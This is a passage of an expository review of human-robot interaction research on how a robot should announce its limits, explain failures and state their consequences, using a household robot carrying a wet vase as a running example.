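### Explaining problems only as they arise

Like any robot of its kind, the reactive robot could explain only the problems it detected. If its microphone picked up nothing, it detected no misunderstanding and said nothing to the guest, whereas the proactive robot's guests already knew what to do.

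In the sample of ten visits per version, the reactive robot also happened to misunderstand people more often than the baseline robot (seven times versus three), although both used the same speech recognition. It sometimes drew attention to errors that didn't matter. When one guest asked it to be quick, the speech recognition added the words "find 500". The robot said it would hurry, then asked the guest to explain "find 500". A home robot that has understood where the vase should go doesn't need to ask about a word it missed.

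A follow-up study found little benefit from late explanations either. Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Conversational Agents*, had 52 people look for recipes with a voice assistant that displayed its suggestions on a screen. One version only asked people to repeat themselves after a misunderstanding, while the other explained what it had understood and what it could do. People spoke in longer sentences to the second version (5.6 words on average, against 4.8), but they rated the conversation no better. After three conversations, their knowledge of the assistant's abilities was also about the same, scoring 3.73 with the explanations and 3.69 without on a scale from −6 to 6.

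Through use, both groups learned much more about what the assistant could do than about what it couldn't. When asked about abilities it lacked, participants most often answered "I do not know". One participant had asked it to read a recipe aloud, and it hadn't. Because it often misheard people, the participant could not tell whether it was unable to read aloud or had misunderstood the request. An owner whose robot leaves the vase on the table has the same difficulty. This is a good reason to state limits outright, since people cannot reliably work them out from failures.

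### Warning about a particular mistake

A robot can give a general warning at the start of a visit or a specific warning about the task it has just been given. *Gracefully Mitigating Breakdowns in Robotic Services* (Lee, Kiesler and colleagues, 2010) tested the second kind in an online study with 317 people. Participants watched a short video of one of two robots, then read an illustrated story in which a character called Chris asks the robot for a can of Coke. In some versions the robot agrees but adds that "it might be hard to identify Coke from other sodas". It returns with a Sprite, then either just says "OK", apologises, offers the drink for free, or offers to try again and suggests that Chris show it a picture of a Coke. Two control groups read a story in which the robot brings the right can.

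The mistake did a lot of damage. Without a warning or any attempt to make up for it, the rating of the service fell from 4.64 to 2.32 out of 5, and trust in the robot fell from 3.81 to 2.86. The warning recovered a small part of this:

| Rating (1–5), after the wrong drink | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Competence of the robot | 3.03 | 3.27 |
| Liking for the robot | 3.28 | 3.61 |
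| Quality of the service | 2.54 | 2.62 |
| Chris's satisfaction | 2.33 | 2.52 |
| Chris's willingness to use the service again | 2.94 | 2.97 |

The first three differences are statistically significant. The paper also marks the difference in service quality as significant, but at 0.08 it is smaller than the standard error of either average (0.09), so this is probably a misprint. People thought better of the robot that had warned Chris, but not of the service, which still left Chris with the wrong drink.

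The robot's response afterwards had more effect on whether people expected Chris to come back. Chris's expected willingness to return rose from 2.66 to 3.06 with an apology and to 3.12 with an offer to try again. A free drink raised satisfaction the most, from 2.16 to 2.68. People who valued a good relationship with waiters responded best to the apology, while those who mainly wanted efficient service responded best to the free drink. None of the three responses significantly changed trust.

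The study has two weaknesses as a test of warnings. The stories with a warning also described the robot as "confused because there are multiple cans", so readers got the narrator's explanation as well as the robot's warning. And no story combined a warning with the right drink, so the study could not test whether a warning makes a successful robot look worse. This matters because most warnings from a fairly reliable robot turn out to be unnecessary.

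The evidence is unsettled, since the two studies found different effects. In the restaurant, an early warning increased people's willingness to use the robot again but not their trust, while in the story about Chris it increased trust but not willingness. This may be partly because the restaurant guests could act on the warning by repeating themselves, whereas Chris could do nothing with it. If the robot had asked Chris to point at the right can, the warning might have improved the service too.

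### Speaking up just before a failure

A robot can warn users at the start or apologise at the end, but it can also announce a problem as soon as it detects one. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) studied this with Fetch, a one-armed robot on a wheeled base. Fetch had to pick a screw out of a bin and put it in a caddy, a tray for parts. It failed because the bin was empty, somebody moved the bin, or the caddy was out of reach. The researchers analysed answers from 186 people, who each watched three videos online. Each video showed a different failure and a different kind of explanation.

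When the baseline robot failed, it reported only that it could not complete its task. The reactive robot also waited until it had failed, but then named the step that had gone wrong, for example that it could not pick up the screw because it could not detect it. The proactive robot used "assumption checkers", which work like the declared-limit checks described earlier but keep running during the task. When a check failed, the robot announced the cause and the step it would be unable to do as a result.

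After each video, people chose the cause of the failure from a list. These are the shares who chose correctly:

| Failure | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Trust, rated from 1 to 7, was 3.66 for the baseline robot, 4.08 for the reactive one and 4.47 for the proactive one. When asked which explanation they preferred, 127 people chose the proactive one, 49 the reactive one and 7 the baseline.

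These results don't establish that robots should speak before they fail, because the proactive robot also gave better information. Only its message contained the real cause, so people who heard it would be more likely to pick that cause from a list no matter when they heard it. A more informative message apparently also made the timing seem better. The baseline and reactive robots spoke at the same moment, yet people rated the reactive robot's timing as more appropriate (4.35 against 3.76). Separating the effects of timing and information would require testing a robot that gives the true cause after the failure, which is technically easy because the same checks can run then.

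In the vase example, the robot should probably say why it can't do the job, and say it early, while the owner can still do something about it. If the shelf is too high, the robot can detect this before it moves and has no reason to wait. If it discovers during the job that the vase is too heavy, it should say so before trying to carry it.

The one good reason for a short delay is that the robot may be able to solve the problem itself. Fetch could retry a step up to three times, and one participant thought it sensible for a robot to troubleshoot before reporting a problem. Another complained that the baseline robot stood still for a long time and then explained nothing. The owner doesn't need to hear about a second look at the shelf that takes two seconds, but if it takes thirty, the robot could say that it is checking the height again.

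### After the failure

People usually notice a robot's physical mistakes without being told. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a field study with a robot that made coffee, found that people reacted to 98% of its errors. When the robot carried on regardless, they reacted again to 64% of the errors that followed. In one case, it dropped a coffee capsule, went through the motions of loading it, closed the lid and brewed a cup of hot water. By contrast, people's faces revealed almost nothing in the conversations about recipes described earlier. This difference suggests that physical mistakes are much easier to notice.

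A robot that announces a limit late has to explain the cause and say whether it will continue, since the person cannot see either. It should also stop when it does so. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) found that how much the robot acknowledges its mistake also matters for trust. A later section covers such reactions.

### Showing a limit through movement

A robot can also mime what it can't do. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) describes how to generate such a gesture automatically, so that it conveys both what the robot is trying to do and why it can't.

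Suppose the vase is full of water and too heavy for the arm. The gripper has closed around it at a position x_f, the point of failure. If the lift had worked, the gripper would have moved to x_d, 30 centimetres higher. The software looks for the movement that most resembles the missing lift but leaves the gripper where it is. Writing the movement as a series of robot postures ξ₀, ξ₁, …, ξ_T, it minimises

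c(ξ; x_f, x_d) + (1/λ) × Σ ‖ξₜ₊₁ − ξₜ‖²

under two conditions: the gripper stays at x_f throughout, and the robot doesn't collide with anything. The sum penalises large jumps from one posture to the next, which keeps the movement smooth, and λ sets how much smoothness counts. The cost c is lower the more the movement looks like the intended one.

The difficulty is defining "looks like". Kwon and colleagues first copied how the arm's joints would have moved, but the elbow went down when the robot was supposed to be lifting. Next they copied the path that the elbow and shoulder would have taken, but a robot trying to push a shelf swung to its left. In the version that worked, the rest of the body makes the motion that the gripper cannot. The elbow goes up if the gripper should go up, and the elbow, shoulder and base move forward if the gripper should push forward.

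For each of these body parts, the software calculates

−(distance the part moves) × (distance the gripper should have moved) × (cos θ)ᵏ

where θ is the angle between the two directions, and adds up the results. The exponent k determines how much direction matters compared with size. Suppose the elbow could rise 20 centimetres straight up, or move 30 centimetres at an angle of 45 degrees. With k = 1, the straight movement scores −600 and the slanted one −636, so the software would choose the slanted one, which looks less like a lift. With k = 3, the value Kwon and colleagues used in their user studies, the slanted movement scores only −318 and the straight one wins.

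The robot performs the gesture, returns to where it started and repeats this twice. In two preliminary studies with 60 people each, participants found the goal and the cause clearer when the attempt was faster than the return, and when the robot made three attempts instead of one.

The main study had 120 participants, who watched videos of a robot that couldn't lift a cup, push a shelf forwards or sideways, open a locked cabinet or turn a locked door handle. Half saw the new gestures, and the others saw the robot repeat the failing action, such as reaching for the cup. With the gestures, 95% picked the right goal, compared with 60% without. Participants also ranked five possible causes of the failure, and the correct one had an average rank of 2.0 with the gestures and 3.0 without. It didn't come first more often partly because the list also included "not strong enough", and no gesture can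 show whether the cup is too heavy or the arm too weak. People who compared the two robots had a stronger wish to help the one that gestured and were more willing to work with it.

For a home robot, the method has several gaps. It covers only tasks in which the gripper can't get where it needs to go, so the robot can't use it to show that its fingers slip on wet glass or that its camera doesn't see a glass shelf. Even the high shelf is awkward, because an arm stretched towards a shelf beyond its reach has hardly any room left to gesture. All five test tasks involved something heavy, fixed or locked, which left the arm bent and free to move. The study also compared gestures with repeated failures, not with speech, and a robot that can say "this is too heavy for me" conveys the same thing in two seconds. Gestures make more sense as a supplement to speech, or for a robot without a voice. A robot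 gripping a glass vase should let go before it gestures.

### Speech, screens, lights and sound

*Human Perception of Robot Failure and Explanation During a Pick-and-Place Task* (Ngo, Carter and Steinfeld, 2024) compared speech with other ways for a robot to explain its failures. In the experiment, 24 people watched a robot fail to move blocks. According to the related thesis (Ngo, 2024), the block was out of reach or the wrong size, the grasp failed, or the robot didn't perceive the block properly. The robot explained itself with head movements alone or combined with arm movements, a projected image or speech. People preferred speech when judging how humanlike the explanations were, and projected images did about as well as the other non-verbal cues. This doesn't show that people understood speech better, but speech has an advantage for announcing limits. A sentence such as "The shelf is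 30 centimetres too high" gives a cause and a measurement, and people need no training to follow it.

At home, speech is the natural first choice when the owner is in the room. But an owner in the garden may not hear it, and it may wake a sleeping baby. A phone message works in both cases, and the owner can read it later.

Noise makes it harder for a robot and a guest to understand each other's speech. Reimann and colleagues ran their restaurant study in a quiet kitchen laboratory, and the robot still failed to recognise about 10% of what people said. Recognition would be worse in a real restaurant. A waiter robot could show its limits and the guest's order on a screen, so that both sides can check what the other has understood.

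Lights work in almost any noise, but they carry very little information. In *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing*, Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues (2025) fitted a cutting robot with LEDs because sound may be impractical in a factory. Green means normal operation, and yellow means a hand is getting close. Red can mean that a hand is too close, that the knife has hit something other than meat, or that the robot isn't confident in the cut it just made. In a demonstration, 20 experts preferred the whole system, which also included automatic stops and a display of the planned cut, to standard equipment. Trained workers can walk over and find out why the light is red. An owner at home may not know whether it means that a vase is too heavy or, more urgently, that a toddler is in the way. A single tone has the same weakness. Lights and tones are useful for getting attention,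 but speech or text should then give the reason.

People with impairments often can't use the channel that suits other users. A deaf owner will miss a spoken warning, and a blind owner will miss a gesture, a light or a screen. A colour-blind owner may not be able to tell red from green, so a light should also flash or change position. The restaurant and recipe studies don't show how well announcements work for these users, because both excluded people with severe hearing or speech impairments. Until somebody tests this, a sensible minimum is to give every important announcement in a form people can hear and in another they can see or feel, such as a phone vibration.

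Announcing a limit through several channels can confuse people if the channels disagree. *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures*, by Pramanick, Rossi and colleagues, notes that earlier research found explanations clearer when they used more than one channel, and examines what happens when the channels conflict. If a robot says it can't lift the vase while its light stays green, the owner gets contradictory messages. The simplest protection is to have the same failed check trigger the words, the light and the message on the phone.

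### People who never chose the robot

A delivery robot passes hundreds of people for every customer it serves. Høystad (2026) writes about these people in *FIT Guidelines*, a set of design guidelines from Delft University of Technology. They are waiting for a bus or walking to work, and they haven't accepted any terms or read a manual. They mostly want to know what the robot is doing and who is responsible for it.

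The guidelines recommend a status display that people can read at a glance, using familiar signs such as brake lights and direction indicators. Constantly flashing lights and scrolling text only distract people. The robot should also carry the operator's name and a phone number or other contact that works whenever the robot is on the street, since people expect to take problems with a robot to its operator.

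Høystad's guidelines are easy to apply to limits, though they don't address them directly. Suppose a delivery robot stops at a kerb that it can't climb. Somebody walking past only needs to know that it has stopped and won't suddenly start again. A wheelchair user whose path it blocks needs a number to call. A person who stops to help needs to know that the kerb is the problem. A steady light, a phone number on the side and a short line of text would serve all of them without the robot speaking aloud to everyone on the street. The text could be "I can't climb this kerb", but it should leave out anything private, such as the fact that the robot is carrying medicine to number 14.

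In a survey, 62 people gave robots that followed the guidelines higher acceptance scores than robots that didn't. They were judging AI-generated images, so the survey doesn't show whether a hurried pedestrian would notice the display or know what to do about a stranded robot.

### Abilities that a body or a voice implies

A robot's appearance makes an impression before the robot announces anything. *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, by Malle, Fischer and colleagues, describes how people infer abilities that a robot doesn't have. When they see an advanced skill, they assume the robot also has the basic skills a human would need for it, but a robot that says "Hi, how are you?" may not understand any speech. People also assume that skills that go together in humans go together in robots, but a robot that can entertain or tutor a child may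 not recognise that the child is choking.

A torso, arms and fingers lead people to expect that a robot can perceive, learn, act and communicate, while eyelashes, skin and clothes lead them to expect feelings and a sense of right and wrong. Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015), who studied how a robot's speech and speed affect its perceived capability, similarly distinguish physical abilities, such as doing laundry, from social ones, such as understanding what somebody says. The home robot's owner can easily take one kind of ability as evidence of the other. With a modern language model, the robot can talk fluently about flower arranging, though its gripper can't hold a wet stem.

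A robot should first mention the limits that would surprise somebody who has just looked at it or talked to it. A robot without arms doesn't need to say that it can't lift a vase, but a robot with five soft fingers and no sense of touch does need to say that it can't feel whether its grip is slipping, because its hand makes it look as if it can.

Malle and colleagues doubt that this will be enough, because people don't read manuals and may respond automatically to eyes, movement and speech, whatever they have been told. A robot that talks about its abilities can also interrupt the activity or make people suspect that something is wrong. The experiments only partly support these doubts. In the story about Chris, the warning changed people's beliefs slightly. Their rating of the task moved from 2.8 to 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very difficult for the robot) to 5 (very easy). In the restaurant,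 the opening announcement made visits more enjoyable. Neither study tested whether people would keep the corrected belief for a week while talking to a charming robot every day.

Designers can leave themselves fewer false impressions to correct by making a robot look and sound only as capable as it is. If a robot understands only ten commands, a list of them on a screen will mislead people less than a voice that makes small talk. If it can't pick up anything fragile, a plain tray may be a better choice than a hand.

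### Announcements for the vase

The table gives a poor and a better announcement for four moments in the vase's journey. The numbers are invented, and a real robot should take them from its own measurements and records.

| Situation | Poor | Better |
|---|---|---|
| The shelf is out of reach, and the robot hasn't moved yet | "I am unable to complete this request." | "That shelf is 30 centimetres too high for me. I can put the vase on the one below." |
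| The glass is wet and likely to slip | "Please note that I sometimes make mistakes." | "The vase is wet, and I drop about half of the wet glasses I carry. Could you dry it first?" |
| The vase turns out to be too heavy when the robot starts to lift it | "Lifting error." | "This is too heavy for me, so I've put it down again. It may work if you pour the water out." |
| The vase has slipped and broken | "The task was not completed. Sorry for the inconvenience." | "I dropped the vase because the glass was wet. I've stopped, and there is broken glass by the table." |

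The poor announcements are all true, but they are too general to help the owner. "I am unable to complete this request" could mean that the shelf is too high, the vase is too heavy or the battery is flat, so the owner can't tell what to change. "I sometimes make mistakes" applies to every job the robot does, so it gives the owner no reason to treat this one differently. The better versions name the cause and, where possible, a way round it. In the last example there is no way round, so the robot tells the owner where the danger is.

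"Too high for me" makes clear that the limit is the robot's, whereas "the shelf is too high" could sound like a complaint about the furniture and leave the owner wondering whether a person should avoid the shelf too. "I can put the vase on the one below" is a promise, so the robot should check that shelf before making it.

The announcements should also get shorter as the owner learns. The sample script for the restaurant robot's opening runs to more than 60 words, and guests heard such an opening on all three visits. Ratings of the proactive robot dropped steeply among people who described themselves as extremely familiar with social robots, although there were only three of them. The recipe assistant handled repetition better by giving its tip only once. If somebody added three ingredients one at a time, it mentioned that they could name several together. The home robot could explain its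 reach in full the first time and later just say "too high, shall I use the lower shelf?" A visitor who asks for the same thing should still get the full explanation.

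## Explaining the consequences

An owner who hears that the vase is wet knows the cause of a problem, but not whether the robot will leave the vase on the table, carry it more slowly or drop it. Under the 2022 recommendation, robots should also explain the consequences of their limits. A consequence statement is the part of a message where the robot tells the user what will or may happen because of a limit or error, and to whom or what.

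### What a message can contain

The consequence is one of six things a robot can tell its owner about a risky job:

| Part | Example | What it helps the owner decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The vase is wet | What to change |
| Odds | The robot drops about half of the wet glasses it carries | Whether to take the risk |
| Way of failing | The glass usually slips as the arm goes up | When to watch |
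| Harm or delay | The vase would shatter on the tiles, next to a child | How much the risk matters |
| The robot's next action | It will leave the vase on the table | Whether to hurry |
| The owner's options | Dry the vase, or put it up by hand | What to do |

It is easy to confuse how a robot fails with the harm that results. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, a 2026 study, used videos of a robot that was supposed to put a water bottle in the bin. In one video, it didn't open its gripper and pushed the bottle instead of picking it up. In another, it froze on the way and went back to its resting position. In a third, it threw away a reusable thermos. The bottle stays out of the bin each time, but freezing only wastes some of the owner's time, while in the third case the owner could lose a thermos. The warning "I may fail at this" applies to all three failures,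 so it doesn't tell the owner which of these consequences to expect.

The harm also depends on circumstances outside the robot. A vase that slips two centimetres above a rug will probably survive, but the same slip at shelf height over tiles will break it.

When a job exceeds a system limit, the robot is certain to fail, and the consequence is usually that the job stays undone. This hardly matters if the robot was meant to fetch a vase. But if a robot that can't climb stairs is supposed to bring someone their heart tablets, it is important to tell the user that the tablets are still in the kitchen.

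The last part can inform the owner or steer them. *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which help people decide, from prescriptive ones, which steer them towards a particular choice. "You could dry it or put it up yourself" is descriptive, and "Please dry it" is prescriptive. A robot that knows little about the owner's plans for the evening should usually offer the choice.

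### What safety labels include

Designers of safety labels have worked on the same problem for decades. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) lists four components of an effective warning: a signal word such as "Danger", a description of the hazard, the consequences of exposure, and instructions for avoiding the hazard.

They advise designers to state the consequences explicitly. "Severe lung injury can result" is better than "You could be injured" because it gives people a reason to comply. In the studies they review, more explicit warnings were associated with better understanding of the hazard, stronger intentions to be careful and more use of protective equipment. The instructions should be just as specific, for instance by naming the type of mask to wear.

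In a more recent example, *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* describes a test of revised labels for acetaminophen (paracetamol), which can damage the liver in high doses. The new labels stated the organ damage more clearly and made the seriousness of an overdose, and what to do about one, more prominent. People who read them had more accurate intentions than people who read the existing labels. Since the designers changed several things at once, the test doesn't show how much explaining the consequence contributed, and people may not act on their intentions.

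A warning doesn't always need all four components. Wogalter and colleagues advise leaving one out if another makes it obvious, and *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*, a review of labels on tobacco, cannabis and opioid medicines, recommends stating the hazard "and/or" the consequences. A robot that says "The soup may spill on your son" doesn't need to add that boiling soup burns, because people already know that. If it says "My wrist motor is overheating", it needs to add that its arm will go limp, because few owners could guess this.

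The four components don't include the probability of harm. A manufacturer printing a label can't give the odds for a particular case because it can't know who will use the product or how, but a robot that keeps a record or runs simulations can give them.

The signal word is useful mainly for distinguishing a risk of injury from a risk of property damage. The *Manufacturer's Guide to Developing Consumer Product Instructions* (Singer, Balliro and Lerner, 2003), written for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, advises manufacturers to omit the safety alert symbol, an exclamation mark in a triangle, when only property is at risk. A robot could likewise reserve one word or tone for danger to people.

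### Why the cause is not enough

The situation awareness-based agent transparency model helps to explain why people need more than a reason. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed it at the US Army Research Laboratory for people who supervise robots and software agents. It builds on an older theory by Endsley, in which a person understands a situation by perceiving what is there, grasping what it means and projecting what will happen next. The model sets out what the machine should show at three matching levels:

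1. its current state, goals and proposed actions
2. its reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account
3. its projection of the future, including predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and how uncertain these predictions are

In the vase example, the robot's next action belongs to level 1, the wet glass to level 2, and the odds of failure, the way it could fail and the harm to level 3. A robot that gives only the cause leaves the owner to project the outcome, even though only the robot has the record of dropped glasses.

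The levels don't have to come in order, and Chen and colleagues suggest that levels 1 and 3 may be enough when time is short. If the vase is already sliding, "I'm losing the vase, it will fall to your left" is more useful than an explanation of why.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several experiments that tested the model. In one, participants watched for threats in a simulated infantry mission while keeping track of a robotic mule on a display. They predicted the mule's future state better when the display included its projections than when it showed only its plans, or its plans and reasons. Part of this gain is trivial, since the fuller display gave some of the answers, such as how long the mule would take to arrive. But the result also means that people who were given the reasons did not work out the consequences as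 well as people who were shown them.

The findings on uncertainty are mixed. Telling people about the mule's level of uncertainty had no further benefit. In another experiment, people choosing plans for unmanned vehicles performed best when the software showed its uncertainty as well as its projections, though they took longer to decide.

Additional detail can also make an explanation less effective. In another study, a software agent recommended route changes for a convoy. When people knew little about the alternative route, giving a reason ("Dense Fog ahead") made them less likely to accept bad advice. This benefit disappeared when the agent added how old the report was ("1 hour"). The review suggests that people found the time hard to interpret. An hour-old fog report might mean that the fog has cleared or spread. "Grip confidence 0.62" would be similarly hard for a vase's owner to interpret.

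The participants in the planning studies were students doing a simulated mission on a screen, with nothing of their own at stake. The owner of a vase has more to lose and would be less patient with a display.

### What people do with success rates and failure descriptions

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, tested level 3 information on household jobs. A robot foundation model is a model that lets a robot attempt many different tasks. They recruited 112 people online and kept data from 101. Each person judged 16 real tasks from three published robot evaluations, such as stacking cups, closing an oven door and moving a banana from the stove to the sink.

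Before each task, people could receive up to four kinds of information:

- the robot's estimated success rate, for example "1/5 times, or 20% of the time"
- its estimate of the most likely way it would fail, such as picking up the wrong object
- its actual success rate on a similar task
- an actual failure on a similar task

Every participant saw all 16 combinations, each with a different task. One combination gave no information. Participants rated their confidence in the robot and how comfortable they would be with it doing the task at home. Then they watched a video of the robot succeeding or failing. The software picked the video at random according to the real success rate.

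Afterwards, most participants agreed that each kind of information was useful: 84% for the success rate on a similar task, 79% for the estimated success rate, 71% for the failure on a similar task and 63% for the estimated failure. High success rates made people more comfortable with the robot, but neither type of failure description did.

Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions of whether the robot would succeed. With it, they were right 61.9% of the time. But they would have been right about 66% of the time if they had always predicted success, since that was the tasks' average success rate, and about 76% of the time if they had predicted success whenever the rate was above 50%.

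The scoring explains some of this shortfall. Sheidlower and colleagues inferred participants' predictions from their confidence instead of asking for them. They counted people as predicting success if they agreed that they were confident in the robot, and as predicting failure if they were neutral or disagreed. A cautious person who saw a rate of 60% and ticked "neutral" was therefore counted as predicting failure. Other participants may have been too confident. When people reported the highest level of confidence, the average estimated success rate was only about 76%.

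The study doesn't show that failure descriptions don't work. They explain how a robot fails, so they could hardly have helped people predict whether it would. There is also no reason for an owner to feel more comfortable after learning that the robot tends to drop things. A fairer test would be whether people prepare for the failure, for example by moving plates out from under the robot's arm, which the study didn't measure.

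The estimates were also more accurate than a real robot's would be, because Sheidlower and colleagues presented the measured success rates as the robot's own estimates.

In a second study, 14 people stood beside a robot arm in a university lobby while it put soup cans on a shelf. It often succeeded, but sometimes hovered over a can, pushed it into the shelf or dropped it on the table. These participants also found all four kinds of information useful. But some asked about harm. One wanted to know whether a failure would "damage anything or anyone", and another worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor.

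The failure descriptions in the online study would not have answered them. The researchers deliberately described only what physically happened, such as the robot dropping a can of Coke on the counter, and left out the harm. Two comments from 14 people are weak evidence, but they fit what the label designers recommend. Participants in the online study had also asked about consequences. Seven wanted to know how bad a failure could be, and eight wanted to know how long the task would take.

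### Helping people fix the problem

Once a robot has failed, its owner needs to know what to do. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied which explanations help people without technical training. Their simulated robot had to move an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and it failed for one of six reasons, for example because the object was hidden or too far away. The 70 participants first diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with the type of explanation assigned to their group:

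| Explanation | Example for a hidden object |
|---|---|
| None | |
| Failed action | It could not find the object |
| Failed action and cause | It could not find the object because something hides it |
| Last success and failed action | It finished scanning, but could not find the object |
| Last success, failed action and cause | It finished scanning, but could not find the object because something hides it |

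Explanations that included the cause improved people's diagnoses more than those that gave only the action, which is unsurprising because the cause was the answer. Whether people chose the right remedy is a more interesting measure, because no explanation mentioned it. People who learned either the cause or the last successful step improved more on this measure than people who got no explanation. Knowing the last successful step narrows down the possible causes. For example, if the robot has finished scanning, it must have reached the table.

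Das and colleagues recommend combining all three elements. The combination helped most clearly with internal faults, which people can't see. The study was too small, with only 13 to 15 people per group, to establish that the full explanation is better than one with just the action and the cause. Participants also chose remedies on a screen and never had to move anything.

Other studies differ on whether one kind of explanation suits every failure. *RFM-HRI* (2026) looked at failures of a robot that fetches medical items. It found that 63.9% of users preferred the robot to explain itself in words, and that their preferences didn't differ significantly between types of failure. But in *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), where people and a robot filled a shelf together, success in resolving a failure depended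 on both the type of failure and the level of explanation. The two findings are compatible if people like the same style of explanation throughout but need more detail for some problems than for others.

### Adapting the explanation to the listener

Khanna and colleagues also found that people's satisfaction with an explanation depended on what the robot had told them before. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, describe software that keeps track of this. It stores each fact a user has learned about the robot, such as that it can't reach everything on the table, along with the date. When the user asks a question, the software looks up related facts and estimates the chance that the user still remembers them:

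P = e^(−λt)

The robot estimates the chance that a user still remembers a fact as e^(−λt), where t is the time since the robot last explained the fact and λ sets how fast people forget. With λ at 0.05 per day, the chance is 70% after a week and 22% after a month. One language model writes a complete explanation, and a second one shortens it if the user probably remembers the background.

In tests with a simulated kitchen assistant and a hospital patrol robot, this two-step version shortened explanations only when the user had related knowledge. The users were also simulated, so nobody yet knows whether real users would find the shorter explanations clearer.

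A designer should decide which parts of a repeated explanation the software may shorten. The reason wet glass slips stays the same, but the possible harm can change. If a toddler is sitting under the shelf, the robot needs to tell the owner that a falling glass could hit the child, even if it has explained its gripper many times.

### Percentages, frequencies and words

The robot can express a probability as a percentage ("50%"), a frequency ("five of the last ten") or a word ("likely"). Sheidlower and colleagues gave people a frequency and a percentage together, so their study can't show which works better. They point out that, in health care, the format strongly affects how people interpret a probability. No experiment discussed here compares the formats for robots, so designers have to choose based on what each one conveys.

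Unlike a percentage, a frequency shows how much evidence there is. Many of the tasks in the study had a success rate of 80% based on four successes in five tries, which is much weaker evidence than 80 successes in 100. A frequency also shows what the robot counted, whether wet glasses, all glasses or everything it has carried. But if the number comes from a simulation, the robot should say "I expect to drop one in five" rather than "I have dropped one in five", because the second would present simulated results as experience.

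Words are quick to say but easy to misread. Gebellí and colleagues' software turns probabilities above 0.9 into "very likely", but an owner might use the same words for 70%. The labels in Conlon and colleagues' trial were even harder to interpret, because "fair" combined the odds with the size of the loss. Words work best next to a number, or when the user would make the same decision anywhere in the range the words could cover.

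Some participants in Sheidlower and colleagues' study wanted a failure rate rather than a success rate. Both give the same information, but "It works four times in five" draws attention to the successes. A robot can avoid favouring either by stating both: "Out of ten, I expect eight to get there and two to fall."

Before a robot attempts a task, the odds of failure help the owner decide whether to let it try. They seem less useful in explanations after a failure. Kontogiorgos (2023), who studies such explanations, argues in *Utilising Explanations to Mitigate Robot Conversational Failures* that people probably find causes more satisfying than probabilities. An owner looking at a broken vase, for example, doesn't want to hear that there was a 50% chance of breaking it.

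### The most likely failure and the worst one

Sheidlower and colleagues showed people the most likely failure, and they recommend that researchers report the worst case too. The two can differ a lot. Suppose that in 1,000 trips with a vase, the robot gets stuck 150 times, breaks the vase without hurting anyone 49 times, and once breaks it so that a shard cuts a child. The owner puts the cost of a delay at €1 and that of a vase at €50, and would consider the injury as bad as losing €20,000:

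| Failure | Chance | Loss | Average loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot gets stuck | 15% | €1 | €0.15 |
| Vase breaks | 4.9% | €50 | €2.45 |
| Vase breaks and cuts the child | 0.1% | €20,000 | €20.00 |

The most likely failure accounts for less than 1% of the average loss, while the rarest accounts for almost 90%. If the robot mentions only that it may get stuck, the owner will think the trip is harmless.

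Always naming the worst case is no better, because almost any household job could injure somebody. A workable rule is to name the most likely failure, and to add the worst one if knowing about it would change what the owner does. In this example it would, because the owner can take the child out of the room. The robot should also give the odds of each failure separately. "There's a 20% chance that I'll fail, and your child could get hurt" is true, but it makes the injury sound 200 times as likely as it is.

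### Fluent explanations that are false

A serious objection to these explanations is that they can be clear, specific and completely wrong. Das and colleagues trained a neural network to write explanations from the robot's internal data, then tested it in an office that wasn't in the training data. On average, ten versions of the network gave the right explanation 82% of the time. When they were wrong, they named another cause just as fluently. For instance, they sometimes attributed a fault in the navigation software to an object being too far away. An owner who believed this would move the object closer, and the robot would fail again.

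In a test with 41 people, those who read the network's explanations did about as well as those who read explanations written by the researchers. That is encouraging, but the researchers used the best of the ten versions, and groups of 12 to 15 people are too small to show that the two kinds of explanation were equally good. An average can also hide cases where a false explanation misled someone.

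Language models make the problem worse because they can produce a plausible reason for anything. Das and colleagues criticise earlier systems that learned to imitate how ordinary people would explain a machine's behaviour. Such explanations don't reflect the machine's decision process, so they can't distinguish failures that look alike from outside. A robot that stops in front of a cup may have failed to see it or failed to find a grip, and a model that guesses from the picture will give whichever explanation sounds more natural.

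The remedy is to tie each claim to something the robot recorded. For the vase, that could work as follows:

1. The robot's checks write a short record: surface wet, according to the camera; wet glasses carried, 10; dropped, 5; child within two metres.
2. The language model gets this record and nothing else, and turns it into sentences.
3. A simple program compares every cause and number in the text with the record. If something doesn't match, the robot uses a fixed sentence instead.
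4. If the record contains no cause, the message admits that.

Gebellí and colleagues' software takes the second step by basing its explanations on the robot's recent logs, but it relies on the logs already containing the true cause. Pathak and Krishna's results with slipping objects showed that finding the cause is harder than explaining it.

Admitting ignorance doesn't seem to lower people's opinion of a robot much. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, people solved puzzles with a robot that made mistakes. One version said only that "something might have gone wrong with me" and asked the person to make any necessary fixes. Participants rated this version higher than one that carried on without saying anything.

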